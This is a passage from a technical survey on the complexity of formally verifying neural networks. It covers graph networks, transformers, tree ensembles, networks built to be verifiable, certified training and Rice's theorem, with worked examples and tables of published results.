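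For truncated ReLU with all the sums in the last row, Benedikt and colleagues use Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether given polynomial equations have a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this in general. The proof represents each unknown by the number of nodes in a group. Addition is easy, and to state that group C has as many nodes as A times B, the formula requires that

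- each node in A has as many edges to nodes in C as there are nodes in B
- each node in C has exactly one incoming edge from a node in A.

For 2 × 3 = 6, two nodes in A each point to three nodes in C, and no two of these edges share a target.

The first condition compares a count of neighbors with a count over the whole graph, and the second uses edges in reverse. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that removing either ability makes the problem decidable. The problem is decidable for networks that use only outgoing edges, even if they freely combine neighbor sums and whole-graph sums. It is also decidable for networks that use edges in both directions, as long as no single layer uses both kinds of sums. The second case was open before, although it is the more common design, since most networks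 use global readout only in the last layer.

Sälzer and Lange's undecidable graph classifiers also sum over the whole graph only at the end. The two results are compatible because those classifiers use ordinary ReLU and real-valued labels, while the 2026 theorem requires truncated ReLU and colors. The theorem does not give a tight bound on the running time.

### Finite precision and global readout

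Storing numbers in a fixed number of bits also leaves only finitely many possible labels, whatever the activation function. As Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard proved in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025), such networks have PSPACE-complete verification if they don't use global readout. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, add global readout and study three kinds of question. In one of their examples, a network should recognize dogs in graphs that link people and animals to their legs, fur and other features. If D is the formula for the network, one can ask

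- whether every node that satisfies D is an animal
- whether some node satisfies D and has at most three legs, since three-legged dogs exist
- whether every node with a given description satisfies D.

The second question is NEXPTIME-complete and the other two are coNEXPTIME-complete, so all three are provably intractable. Reachability for a feedforward network stored in a finite format is only NP-complete, so the higher complexity comes from the unlimited graphs, not from rounding.

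The algorithm sorts nodes into types by the value that each part of the formula takes at the node. With n bits per number and m parts, there are at most 2ⁿᵐ types. If two nodes have the same type, redirecting one node's outgoing edges to the other's targets changes no value in the graph. The algorithm therefore needs only one set of targets and a node count for each type. It describes these in an exponentially long formula, which it can solve with an exponentially long certificate.

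To prove hardness, Chernobrovkin and colleagues use the problem of covering a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid with colored tiles so that adjacent colors match. Each square becomes a node with binary coordinates, and whole-graph counts limit the number of nodes so that they form a proper grid. A short formula with n = 10 can thus force a graph to have more than a million nodes.

The proof for the decision procedure assumes that each node adds its neighbors' values in order of size, since rounding can make the result depend on the order. It also treats adding the same value c times as multiplying it by c, which is correct for some fixed-point formats but not for floating-point numbers.

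If the specification limits the number of nodes to N, with N written in unary, the second question becomes NP-complete and the other two coNP-complete, because a whole graph is then small enough to serve as a certificate. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype that translates this version into a C program and passes it to the software verifier ESBMC. They first tried it on a tiny network with three layers and three numbers per label.

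| Nodes | Possible directed graphs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 s |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 s |
| 3 | 512 | 0.8 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 34 million | 10 s |
| 6 | 69 billion | 33 s |

The running time grows much more slowly than the number of graphs, but at the largest sizes tested it still roughly triples with each added node. The prototype was far slower on a trained network, even though it had only one layer and two numbers per label. Verification took 17 seconds for graphs with one node and an hour and a half for graphs with two. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes.

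## Transformers

Large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer reads a *word*, which is a sequence of symbols of any length. As with graph networks, one specification can therefore cover infinitely many inputs of different sizes.

A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector, which usually also encodes the symbol's position. Each layer then updates all the vectors through *attention*. For every position i, an attention head scores each position j using the vectors at i and j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the vectors. A small feedforward network combines this average with the old vector at i.

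Trained models normally use *softmax* attention, in which a position with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Theorists often study *hard attention* instead, which gives weight only to positions with the highest score. If several positions tie, average-hard attention divides the weight equally among them, while unique-hard attention gives it all to the leftmost or the rightmost.

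### Does the transformer accept any word?

An *encoder* processes the whole word once and accepts it if the output at the last position is 1. The *satisfiability problem* is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one word.

Many verification questions can be reduced to satisfiability, the question of whether an encoder accepts any word. Suppose an encoder should accept a message only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. A violation is a message that the encoder accepts even though some key is not immediately followed by a value. One can extend the encoder to accept exactly these messages, and the property then holds if and only if the extended encoder accepts nothing. Robustness can be checked in the same way, by searching for a small variation of a given word that the encoder misclassifies. Conversely, "the encoder rejects every word" is itself a specification,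 so verification is at least as hard as satisfiability for any specification language that can express it.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that satisfiability is undecidable for encoders with average-hard attention, a sufficiently informative position encoding, and attention scores that a small ReLU network computes from products of numbers at the two positions being compared. They exclude models that generate text step by step, because these can simulate any computer and almost every question about them is undecidable. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax models can simulate any computer if they write out intermediate steps.

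### Checking a tiling with attention

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem with finitely many types of square tile and rules for which types can go side by side and which can go one above the other. The tiles must fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with given types. Each row can record a computer's memory at one moment, and the vertical rules can force each row to follow from the one before. A triangle is enough because a machine that starts at the left end of its memory can reach only one more cell per step. Since the number of rows has no limit, deciding whether a tiling exists would solve the halting problem.

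A word can list the tiles row by row. For example, ABCDEFGHIJ stands for the rows A, BC, DEF and GHIJ. The encoder uses four layers to determine which tiles are neighbors. With positions numbered from 0, position j stores j and the sum 0 + 1 + … + j. These sums (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) are also the positions where the rows start.

Consider tile E, at position 4.

1. The first layer gives position j the score −max(0, sum at j − 4). The sums 0, 1 and 3 are at most 4, so three positions tie for the highest score and each gets the weight ⅓. Only position 0 carries a marker with the value 1, so the average of the markers is ⅓. In general this average is one divided by the row number.
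2. The second layer uses the score −|(j + 1)·⅓ − 1|, which is highest at j = 2. The sum stored there is 3, so E's row starts at position 3 and E is the second tile in row 3.
3. The third layer has three heads, which look at the previous position, the next position, and the position one row further down. For E, the last of these is 4 + 3 = 7, where H stands. Small ReLU networks output 0 if the tiles match and a positive number otherwise.
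4. In the fourth layer, the last position averages the errors from the whole word. The encoder outputs 1 only if this average is zero.

The encoder therefore accepts a word exactly when the word describes a valid tiling. The numbers involved grow no faster than a fixed power of the word's length, so the proof still works if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length. About 80 bits are enough for a word of a million symbols.

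Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax attention is also undecidable. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that it is, even for two attention layers without positional information. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, as does the proof for graph networks that combine several kinds of sums.

Attention can multiply counts. Suppose a word has two a's, three b's, six c's and an end marker, 12 symbols in all. If all scores are equal, softmax computes averages, so the first layer can compute at every position the fraction of a's, 2/12, and the fraction of end markers, 1/12. Positions with a b keep the first fraction, positions with a c keep the second, and the next layer averages again. The b's contribute 3 × 2/144 and the c's 6 × 1/144. In general, these contributions are equal exactly when the number of c's is the number of a's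 times the number of b's. With such products and sums, a transformer can check whether the letter counts solve a given system of polynomial equations.

### Shorter words and fewer bits

Limiting the length of the word makes satisfiability decidable for any encoder that an algorithm can run. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that for encoders at least as expressive as theirs, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. The same pattern holds for a limit on the number of passes through a recurrent network. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that, for inputs of limited length, proving that a transformer never gives a certain output is coNP-complete even when the transformer has only two attention layers with one head each.

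Deployed language models have a maximum input length, so a violation can serve as a certificate of manageable size. But violations can be hard to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

Fixed precision also makes satisfiability decidable without a limit on word length. Suppose the encoder stores every number in b bits, uses softmax or average-hard attention, and has a position encoding that repeats after some period. Its attention weights and averages then have only finitely many possible values. In a very long word, the encoder must reach the same combination of values at two points a whole number of periods apart. Removing the text between them does not change the answer, provided every block in it also occurs elsewhere. Any encoder that accepts a word therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts satisfiability in NEXPTIME.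 Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also prove NEXPTIME-hardness, but only for encoders whose position encoding can be arbitrary.

### Very large counters in small transformers

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a higher complexity for a different model. These transformers use unique-hard attention and, instead of position encoding, *masking*, which restricts a head to earlier positions or to later ones. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one word is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same words.

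The proof starts with a transformer that accepts only words containing a complete binary count, such as

0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

At each # sign, a head finds the previous #, and the transformer checks that the number has increased by one. An N-bit counter forces the word to have 2ᴺ blocks, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

If the count restarts after reaching its maximum, each full count can hold one row of a tiling 2ᴺ tiles wide. To check the vertical rules, each tile must be compared with its neighbor in the previous row, which is the most recent tile with the same number. If the bits are stored as 1 and −1, the dot product of two numbers' bit vectors is N when the numbers are equal and at most N − 2 otherwise. All tiles with the same number therefore tie for the highest attention score, and a head that picks the rightmost one finds the neighbor in the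 previous row.

The word can have any number of rows, so it can describe a computation that uses 2ᴺ memory cells and runs for as long as necessary. With N = 10, the computation has 1,024 cells, enough to count to 2¹⁰²⁴. The shortest word the transformer accepts can therefore have doubly exponential length.

This also makes these transformers *succinct*, meaning that they describe some sets of words in far less space than other formalisms do. If a finite automaton accepts any word, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an equivalent automaton needs at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ states. Equivalent fixed-precision recurrent networks and formulas of linear temporal logic must be exponentially larger than the transformer. A verifier that translates the transformer into one of these forms has to construct this larger representation. For temporal logic, the growth is at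 most exponential, and satisfiability of the resulting formula can be checked in memory polynomial in its size, which gives the EXPSPACE upper bound.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that their result holds even with a constant number of bits per number. This does not contradict the NEXPTIME bound for fixed precision, because the two models differ in which positions attention can single out. Without masking, and with positional encodings that repeat, a head cannot find the most recent match in a long word, so removing repeated text is harmless. With masking and rightmost tie-breaking, the removed text might contain the match that a later position attends to. If every head instead picks the leftmost match among earlier positions, satisfiability is again in NEXPTIME.

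| Attention | Positions | Precision or length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard | Informative encoding | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | No information | Unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Average-hard | Informative encoding | Length limit in unary | NP-complete |
| Average-hard | Informative encoding | Length limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
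| Softmax or average-hard | Periodic encoding | Fixed precision | In NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or average-hard | Any encoding | Fixed precision | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard, rightmost match | Masking of later positions | Fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard, leftmost match | Masking of later positions | Fixed precision | In NEXPTIME |

Typical language models combine softmax, masking and fixed precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct such transformers are.

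### Compact proofs

These theorems concern the worst case over all weights. For one trained transformer, a person may be able to work out how it solves its task and use that knowledge to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct a network's learned algorithm from its weights.

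"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. The bounds cover accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Each proof combines a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy with the result of running that calculation. The paper measures the length of a proof by the number of operations in the calculation.

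The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The researchers used these and other regularities to build 102 proof strategies, including the following.

| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
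| Avoid going through all triples of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention computes an average. To prove the answer right for (5, 9, 40, 12), it is essentially enough to check inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12), which keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other positions with a single repeated number. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

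The shorter proofs bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each, instead of checking every triple. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y plus a small error, where y lies between 0 and 10. Separate bounds allow a total near −10, although the true total is always near zero. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part removes most of this gap, and accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

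Better understanding allowed shorter proofs, and among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that more closely matched the researchers' simplified description. But no strategy gave a proof that was both as short as those from the last two and nearly exact. Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no apparent structure as the main obstacle. The matrix that determines attention between numbers is almost entirely described by one component, about 620 times as strong as the next, but it is also a product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each factor separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the proof useless. A deep model has many more such products. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors do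 not accumulate.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound, and cites follow-up work by Wu and others and by Jaburi and others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead certifies the selection of a circuit, the part of a network that an interpretability method identifies as responsible for some behavior. The certificate guarantees that this selection stays the same after a small number of changes to the dataset used to find the circuit. The method runs on a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but does not bound the transformer's accuracy.

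### Robustness of trained transformers

Most robustness proofs for transformers use bound propagation, as for ReLU networks. Attention makes the bounds looser because the scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and because softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one step of this problem exactly: finding the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of fixed values when only an interval is known for each score. The minimum always occurs when the scores of some number of the smallest values are at their upper limits and all others are at their lower limits, so a verifier needs to compare only K + 1 cases for K positions. For the values 1, 2 and 4, with all scores between 0 and 1, the four candidates are 2.33, 1.85, 1.89 and 2.33, so the minimum is 1.85. No method can give a better bound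 without information about how the scores depend on each other.

The gain is large for small models. The share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8% on a transformer that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that exact methods can solve small instances but do not scale to ordinary softmax attention.

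The largest transformers with deterministic robustness results appear to be versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze the small version, which has 124 million parameters. They let every number in the input token embeddings change by up to ε and try to certify that an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token. They test two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words, using 60 sentences. For one head, the property held on every sentence at ε = 0.0005 and on 95% of them at ε = 0.001. For the other, the method could certify only one sentence at ε = 0.0005. At ε = 0.002, it could certify neither head.

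These first-layer results are strict proofs, apart from rounding. For deeper layers and the whole network, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, and found none, but a sampled estimate does not guarantee soundness. They also applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, where it certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks failed to find a violation in 90.9% of those cases, so the property may hold much more often than the method can certify.

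The permitted changes are also small, at 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original, so the result does not guarantee robustness to replacing even a single word.

Deterministic certificates exist for much larger networks without attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these certificates to image classifiers with billions of parameters. It avoids attention partly because there is no simple limit on how much attention can magnify a change. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a narrower question. It bounds the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful, so each guarantee covers one prompt.

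## Models restricted so that they can be verified

LipNeXt omits attention so that its image classifiers can be certified. More generally, developers can choose a class of models that is easy to verify and then train a model within it. The class can't represent some functions, and training may fail to find others that it can. Decision trees show both the benefit and these limitations most clearly.

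### One tree and many trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x is at most 10, and gives a class or a score when it reaches a leaf. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval for each feature. To check whether a small change can alter a tree's answer, a verifier measures the distance from the input to every box with a different answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes time linear in the size of the tree.

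Most applications use ensembles, which combine many trees by adding their scores or letting them vote. Suppose one tree has three leaves, another has two, and a positive total means "accept". The input is x = 11 and y = 4, and each feature may change by up to 2. The table gives the total score wherever two leaf boxes overlap.

| First tree | Second tree: x ≤ 12 (score 2) | Second tree: x > 12 (score −1) |
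|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 (score −1) | 1 | no such input |
| x > 10, y ≤ 5 (score 3) | 5 | 2 |
| x > 10, y > 5 (score 2) | 4 | 1 |

The lowest score in each tree is −1, so a verifier that treats the trees separately computes a lowest total of −2 and raises a false alarm. But no x is both at most 10 and above 12, so no input scores −1 in both trees. The lowest total that any input produces is 1, so the classification is robust.

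Two small trees need only six intersections, but 100 trees with 64 leaves each have more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible because no input reaches all the leaves in the combination. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point. Chen and colleagues use this property to show that K trees with n leaves each and d features have at most on the order of (2Kn)^d possible combinations. As with ReLU networks, verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of features, and an image of a handwritten digit has 784.

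The problem is NP-complete in general, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They turn each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree that tests the clause's variables, counting values above 0.5 as true. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. The leaf at the end of that path scores −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf scores 1. A satisfying assignment gives a total of m, but even one false clause brings it to −1 or less.

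Verifiers can still handle some large ensembles by computing bounds instead of exact results. Chen and colleagues tested an ensemble of 200 trees that classifies digits and certified 78% of test images against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. Their method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification time grew exponentially with model size.

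### Keeping the thresholds apart

In the hard instances, many trees test the same feature at the same threshold. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) excludes these cases by requiring ensembles to be *large-spread*, which means that whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest permitted change to a feature. A feature can only cross thresholds within k of its original value, and two such thresholds are at most 2k apart, so changing one feature can affect at most one tree.

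The example above violates the condition, because k is 2 and the thresholds for x are 10 and 12. If the second threshold were 15, the condition would hold. An attacker could then never face a conflict like the one in the table, where fooling one tree required lowering x and fooling the other required raising it.

For an odd number of trees that vote, the verifier works as follows.

1. For each tree, it finds the smallest change that makes the tree vote for the wrong class.
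2. If changes of size k or less can fool only a minority of the trees, the classification is robust.
3. Otherwise, it takes the smallest changes that together fool a bare majority, and checks whether their combined size exceeds k.

Suppose the limit k on an attacker's changes is 1, and changes of 0.5 and 0.8 fool two of three trees. If k limits the change to each feature separately, the larger change, 0.8, is within the limit and the attack succeeds. If k limits the sum of all changes, the attack would need 1.3, so the classification is robust. The procedure is sound and complete, and it takes time proportional to N + m log m for m trees with N nodes in total.

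Training a large-spread ensemble is harder than verifying one. Calzavara and colleagues prove that selecting a large-spread ensemble of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard. In their data, any two trees of an ordinary forest conflicted because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds, so their algorithm changes trees as well as selecting them. It trains a forest several times larger than necessary, starts with a random tree, and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards the tree if conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds.

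The table compares ensembles of 101 trees on four two-class tasks, under the largest changes tested. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes.

| Task | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (2 or 6) | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
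| Clothing (T-shirt or dress) | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The ranges appear where SILVA, the verifier for ordinary ensembles, ran out of time on some inputs. The restriction did not reduce accuracy on digits, but reduced it by nine or ten percentage points on malware and spam. The loss on spam is considerable, since always choosing the more common class would be right 70% of the time. The loss is smaller for smaller changes, and with k = 0.0002, accuracy on spam fell by only three points.

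The new verifier checked all of the roughly 4,200 test images of digits in 129 seconds. SILVA, run on the ordinary ensemble with a limit of two minutes per image, took more than six hours and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled only two more of them.

The condition also limits how many trees can test the same feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 0.015, at most 34 trees can test it. A larger k requires wider gaps, so the developer has to choose k before training.

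### Scores instead of votes

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones and sums their scores. If each feature can change independently by up to k, the verifier adds up the worst score an attacker can reach in each tree, which takes linear time. In the example with the second threshold moved to 15, this gives −1 + 2 = 1, the correct minimum.

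If k limits the sum of all changes, however, verification is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles when the trees produce scores instead of votes. Every wrong vote counts the same, so an attacker of a voting ensemble should choose the smallest changes. But a larger change may have a larger effect on a score, so the attacker then faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The verifier uses a standard algorithm for that problem, which is fast as long as the sizes of the changes are small whole numbers.

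The training method is simpler than the one for voting. It extends the boosting library LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. Accuracy on the digit, clothing and spam datasets was the same as with ordinary boosting for independent changes, but fell by up to three points for the other types of change. Later trees can apparently compensate for the thresholds they are not allowed to use.

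For the largest independent changes, checking 500 inputs on the restricted ensembles took four seconds each for clothing and spam, while SILVA took 3,448 and 2,142 seconds on ordinary ensembles of the same size. On digits, both took three seconds, and for the smallest changes SILVA was faster. The ordinary digit ensemble happened to be easy to verify, but its training did not guarantee this.

### Policies distilled into trees

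A decision tree can also replace a neural network that has already learned a task. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural controller. The method runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state, and retrains the tree on these examples. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would have worse consequences.

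The three researchers obtained a decision tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong, and another that provably stabilizes a pole on a moving cart. A tree divides the states into boxes and chooses one action in each, so a verifier can combine it with a model of the game or the physics without computing bounds on any neuron's output.

The proofs apply to the tree, not the network it imitates. The method also needs a small number of meaningful inputs, such as the position and speed of the ball, because each branching point in the tree tests a single feature, and a single pixel reveals little about what is happening in a game.

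### Networks that are easy by construction

The simplest way to restrict a neural network is to use only linear nodes, which reduces reachability to linear programming. But any number of linear layers in sequence compute a single linear function, so such a network can't compute the larger of two numbers. It can't even give positive outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative ones on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because a linear function's outputs have the same sum on both pairs of inputs.

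A network is *monotone by construction* if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease. Raising an input then never lowers the output. Over a box of inputs, the output is smallest when all inputs are at their lower limits and largest when all are at their upper limits, so two runs of the network give exact bounds. Verifying monotonicity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks in general, but here the construction guarantees it.

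The network can no longer represent a function that falls as an input rises, unless the designer knows this in advance and reverses the sign of that input. The restriction suits some credit scores but not images, since brightening a pixel can count for or against a class depending on the other pixels. With ReLU neurons, the output also can't level off after rising, so the network can't compute min(x, 1). Truncated ReLU removes this second limit.

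*Input-convex* ReLU networks can have any weights in the first layer but only nonnegative weights after it. Their outputs are convex functions, so a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. A linear program that minimizes the output places every neuron on the lower edges of its triangle relaxation, where the relaxation is exact. The verifier can therefore prove that the output is always at least c, or find a violation, in polynomial time.

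Proving that an input-convex network's output is at most c is still coNP-complete, because Soltanalian's network for Max-Cut, which adds up the distances between pairs of inputs, is input-convex. However, a convex function on a box takes its largest value at one of the corners, so a network with ten inputs needs only 1,024 runs. Froese and colleagues add that, for input-convex networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the sum of the changes in the inputs. This is NP-hard for general ReLU networks.

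An easily computed lower bound is enough for some purposes. If a malware detector raises an alarm when its output is positive, a positive lower bound on the output over all small changes to a malicious file proves that none of those changes can prevent the alarm. However, an input-convex network can't give a low output at x = 0 and x = 2 and a high one at x = 1. A classifier that compares two convex scores can represent such patterns, because the difference of two convex functions may not be convex, but for the same reason a lower bound on that difference is no longer easy to compute.

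*Lipschitz-bounded* networks limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, moving the input by a distance r changes each class score by at most r. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by g, no input change smaller than g/2 can alter the classification. Certifying an input takes a single run of the network, whatever the network's size.

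Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so designers limit each layer's constant and multiply the limits to bound the network's. This bound can be higher than the true constant. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has a constant of 1, but the two layers that compute it each have a constant of √2 under Euclidean distance, so the bound is 2. Some designs therefore replace ReLU with operations that sort their inputs, which can compute |x| with a bound of 1. The network still can't represent functions steeper than its bound, so it can't confidently separate two classes whose examples lie very close together.

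### Training the weights for tight bounds

Certified training keeps an ordinary architecture and changes the training objective. Most methods use interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the calculation for a layer, which multiplies the half-widths of the input intervals by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. The earlier example that computes 2x₁ as the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore gets an interval twice as wide as necessary. A network that multiplies x₁ by 2 directly gets the exact interval.

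Certified training calculates the worst classification error that the bounds allow and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It therefore favors weights for which the bounds are tight, which ordinary training does not. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the loosest bounds work best in training because the resulting error changes more smoothly as the weights change.

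Training on the bounds alone makes a network much less accurate, so newer methods combine them with *adversarial training*, which trains on the worst inputs an attack can find. De Palma uses both and also trains a "student" network to reproduce the internal features of a "teacher" that has the same architecture but had only adversarial training.

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. In the following comparison, every color value may change by up to 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. A branch-and-bound verifier ran for up to ten minutes per image.

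| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The certified figures in the table cover only the first 500 test images. On the full test set, averaged over six training runs, the students reach 81.6% standard accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 55.2% and 35.1% at 8/255.

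The verifier can prove almost nothing about the teachers, although they already resist most of the attacks that the students resist. The loss in standard accuracy, about seven points at 2/255 and 23 at 8/255, can therefore be read as the result of making the network verifiable. A better verifier would recover little of the 23-point loss, because the student's certified accuracy is already close to its accuracy under attack.

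In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) support this reading for larger changes. They tuned four methods automatically and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255 the methods performed similarly, and the oldest, which uses only interval bounds and ordinary training error, was still among the best when standard accuracy had priority. They conclude that progress at this size has stalled.

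The same experiments also support the more hopeful reading that better training is reducing the accuracy lost to verifiability. With changes of 2/255, careful tuning raised the standard accuracy of one older method nearly six points above the best published result, and a newer method gained more than one point in both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, with changes of 1/255, another gained about two points in both. Part of the accuracy loss attributed to verifiability was therefore due to poor tuning. De Palma's use of a teacher also improved both measures at 2/255, raising standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

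Nearly all these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, every method's results got worse.

Making a network verifiable still lowers its accuracy, but the drop is shrinking for small input perturbations. For larger ones it has hardly changed, though nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. The relaxation barrier does not show this, because it rules out only exact bounds, and nearly exact ones would be enough. Architecture also matters. De Palma points out that Lipschitz-bounded networks do better than ReLU networks at a perturbation size of 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits there.

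## General AI systems and arbitrary programs

Restricting a model makes it easier to verify, but developers of general AI systems want their systems to do more. Given enough time and storage, an AI agent that can write and run programs can perform any computation a computer can. A verifier for all such agents would therefore have to verify arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules this out for nearly every property people care about.

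### Rice's theorem

Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. A program's behavior consists of the inputs on which it stops and the outputs it gives for them. Returning 0 on every input is a behavioral property, but having at most 100 instructions is not, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not.

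Suppose a verifier could decide whether any given program ever outputs the word "launch". Take a program M and an input w, and write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run M on w and discard whatever it outputs.
2. Output "launch".

If M stops on w, Q outputs "launch". If M runs forever, Q never gets to its second step. The verifier could therefore determine whether M stops on w just by reading Q. This would work for every M and w, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

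The proof for other properties differs only in the second step. If a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, choose some program that has it, and let the second step of Q run that program on Q's own input. Q then has the property exactly when M stops on w. If the program that never stops has the property, choose one that lacks it instead.

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial semantic property correctly for every program. People can still prove that a particular program has such a property, and algorithms can decide some properties for restricted classes of systems, such as ReLU networks. A verifier can also be sound for all programs, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe one, if it is allowed to reject some safe programs.

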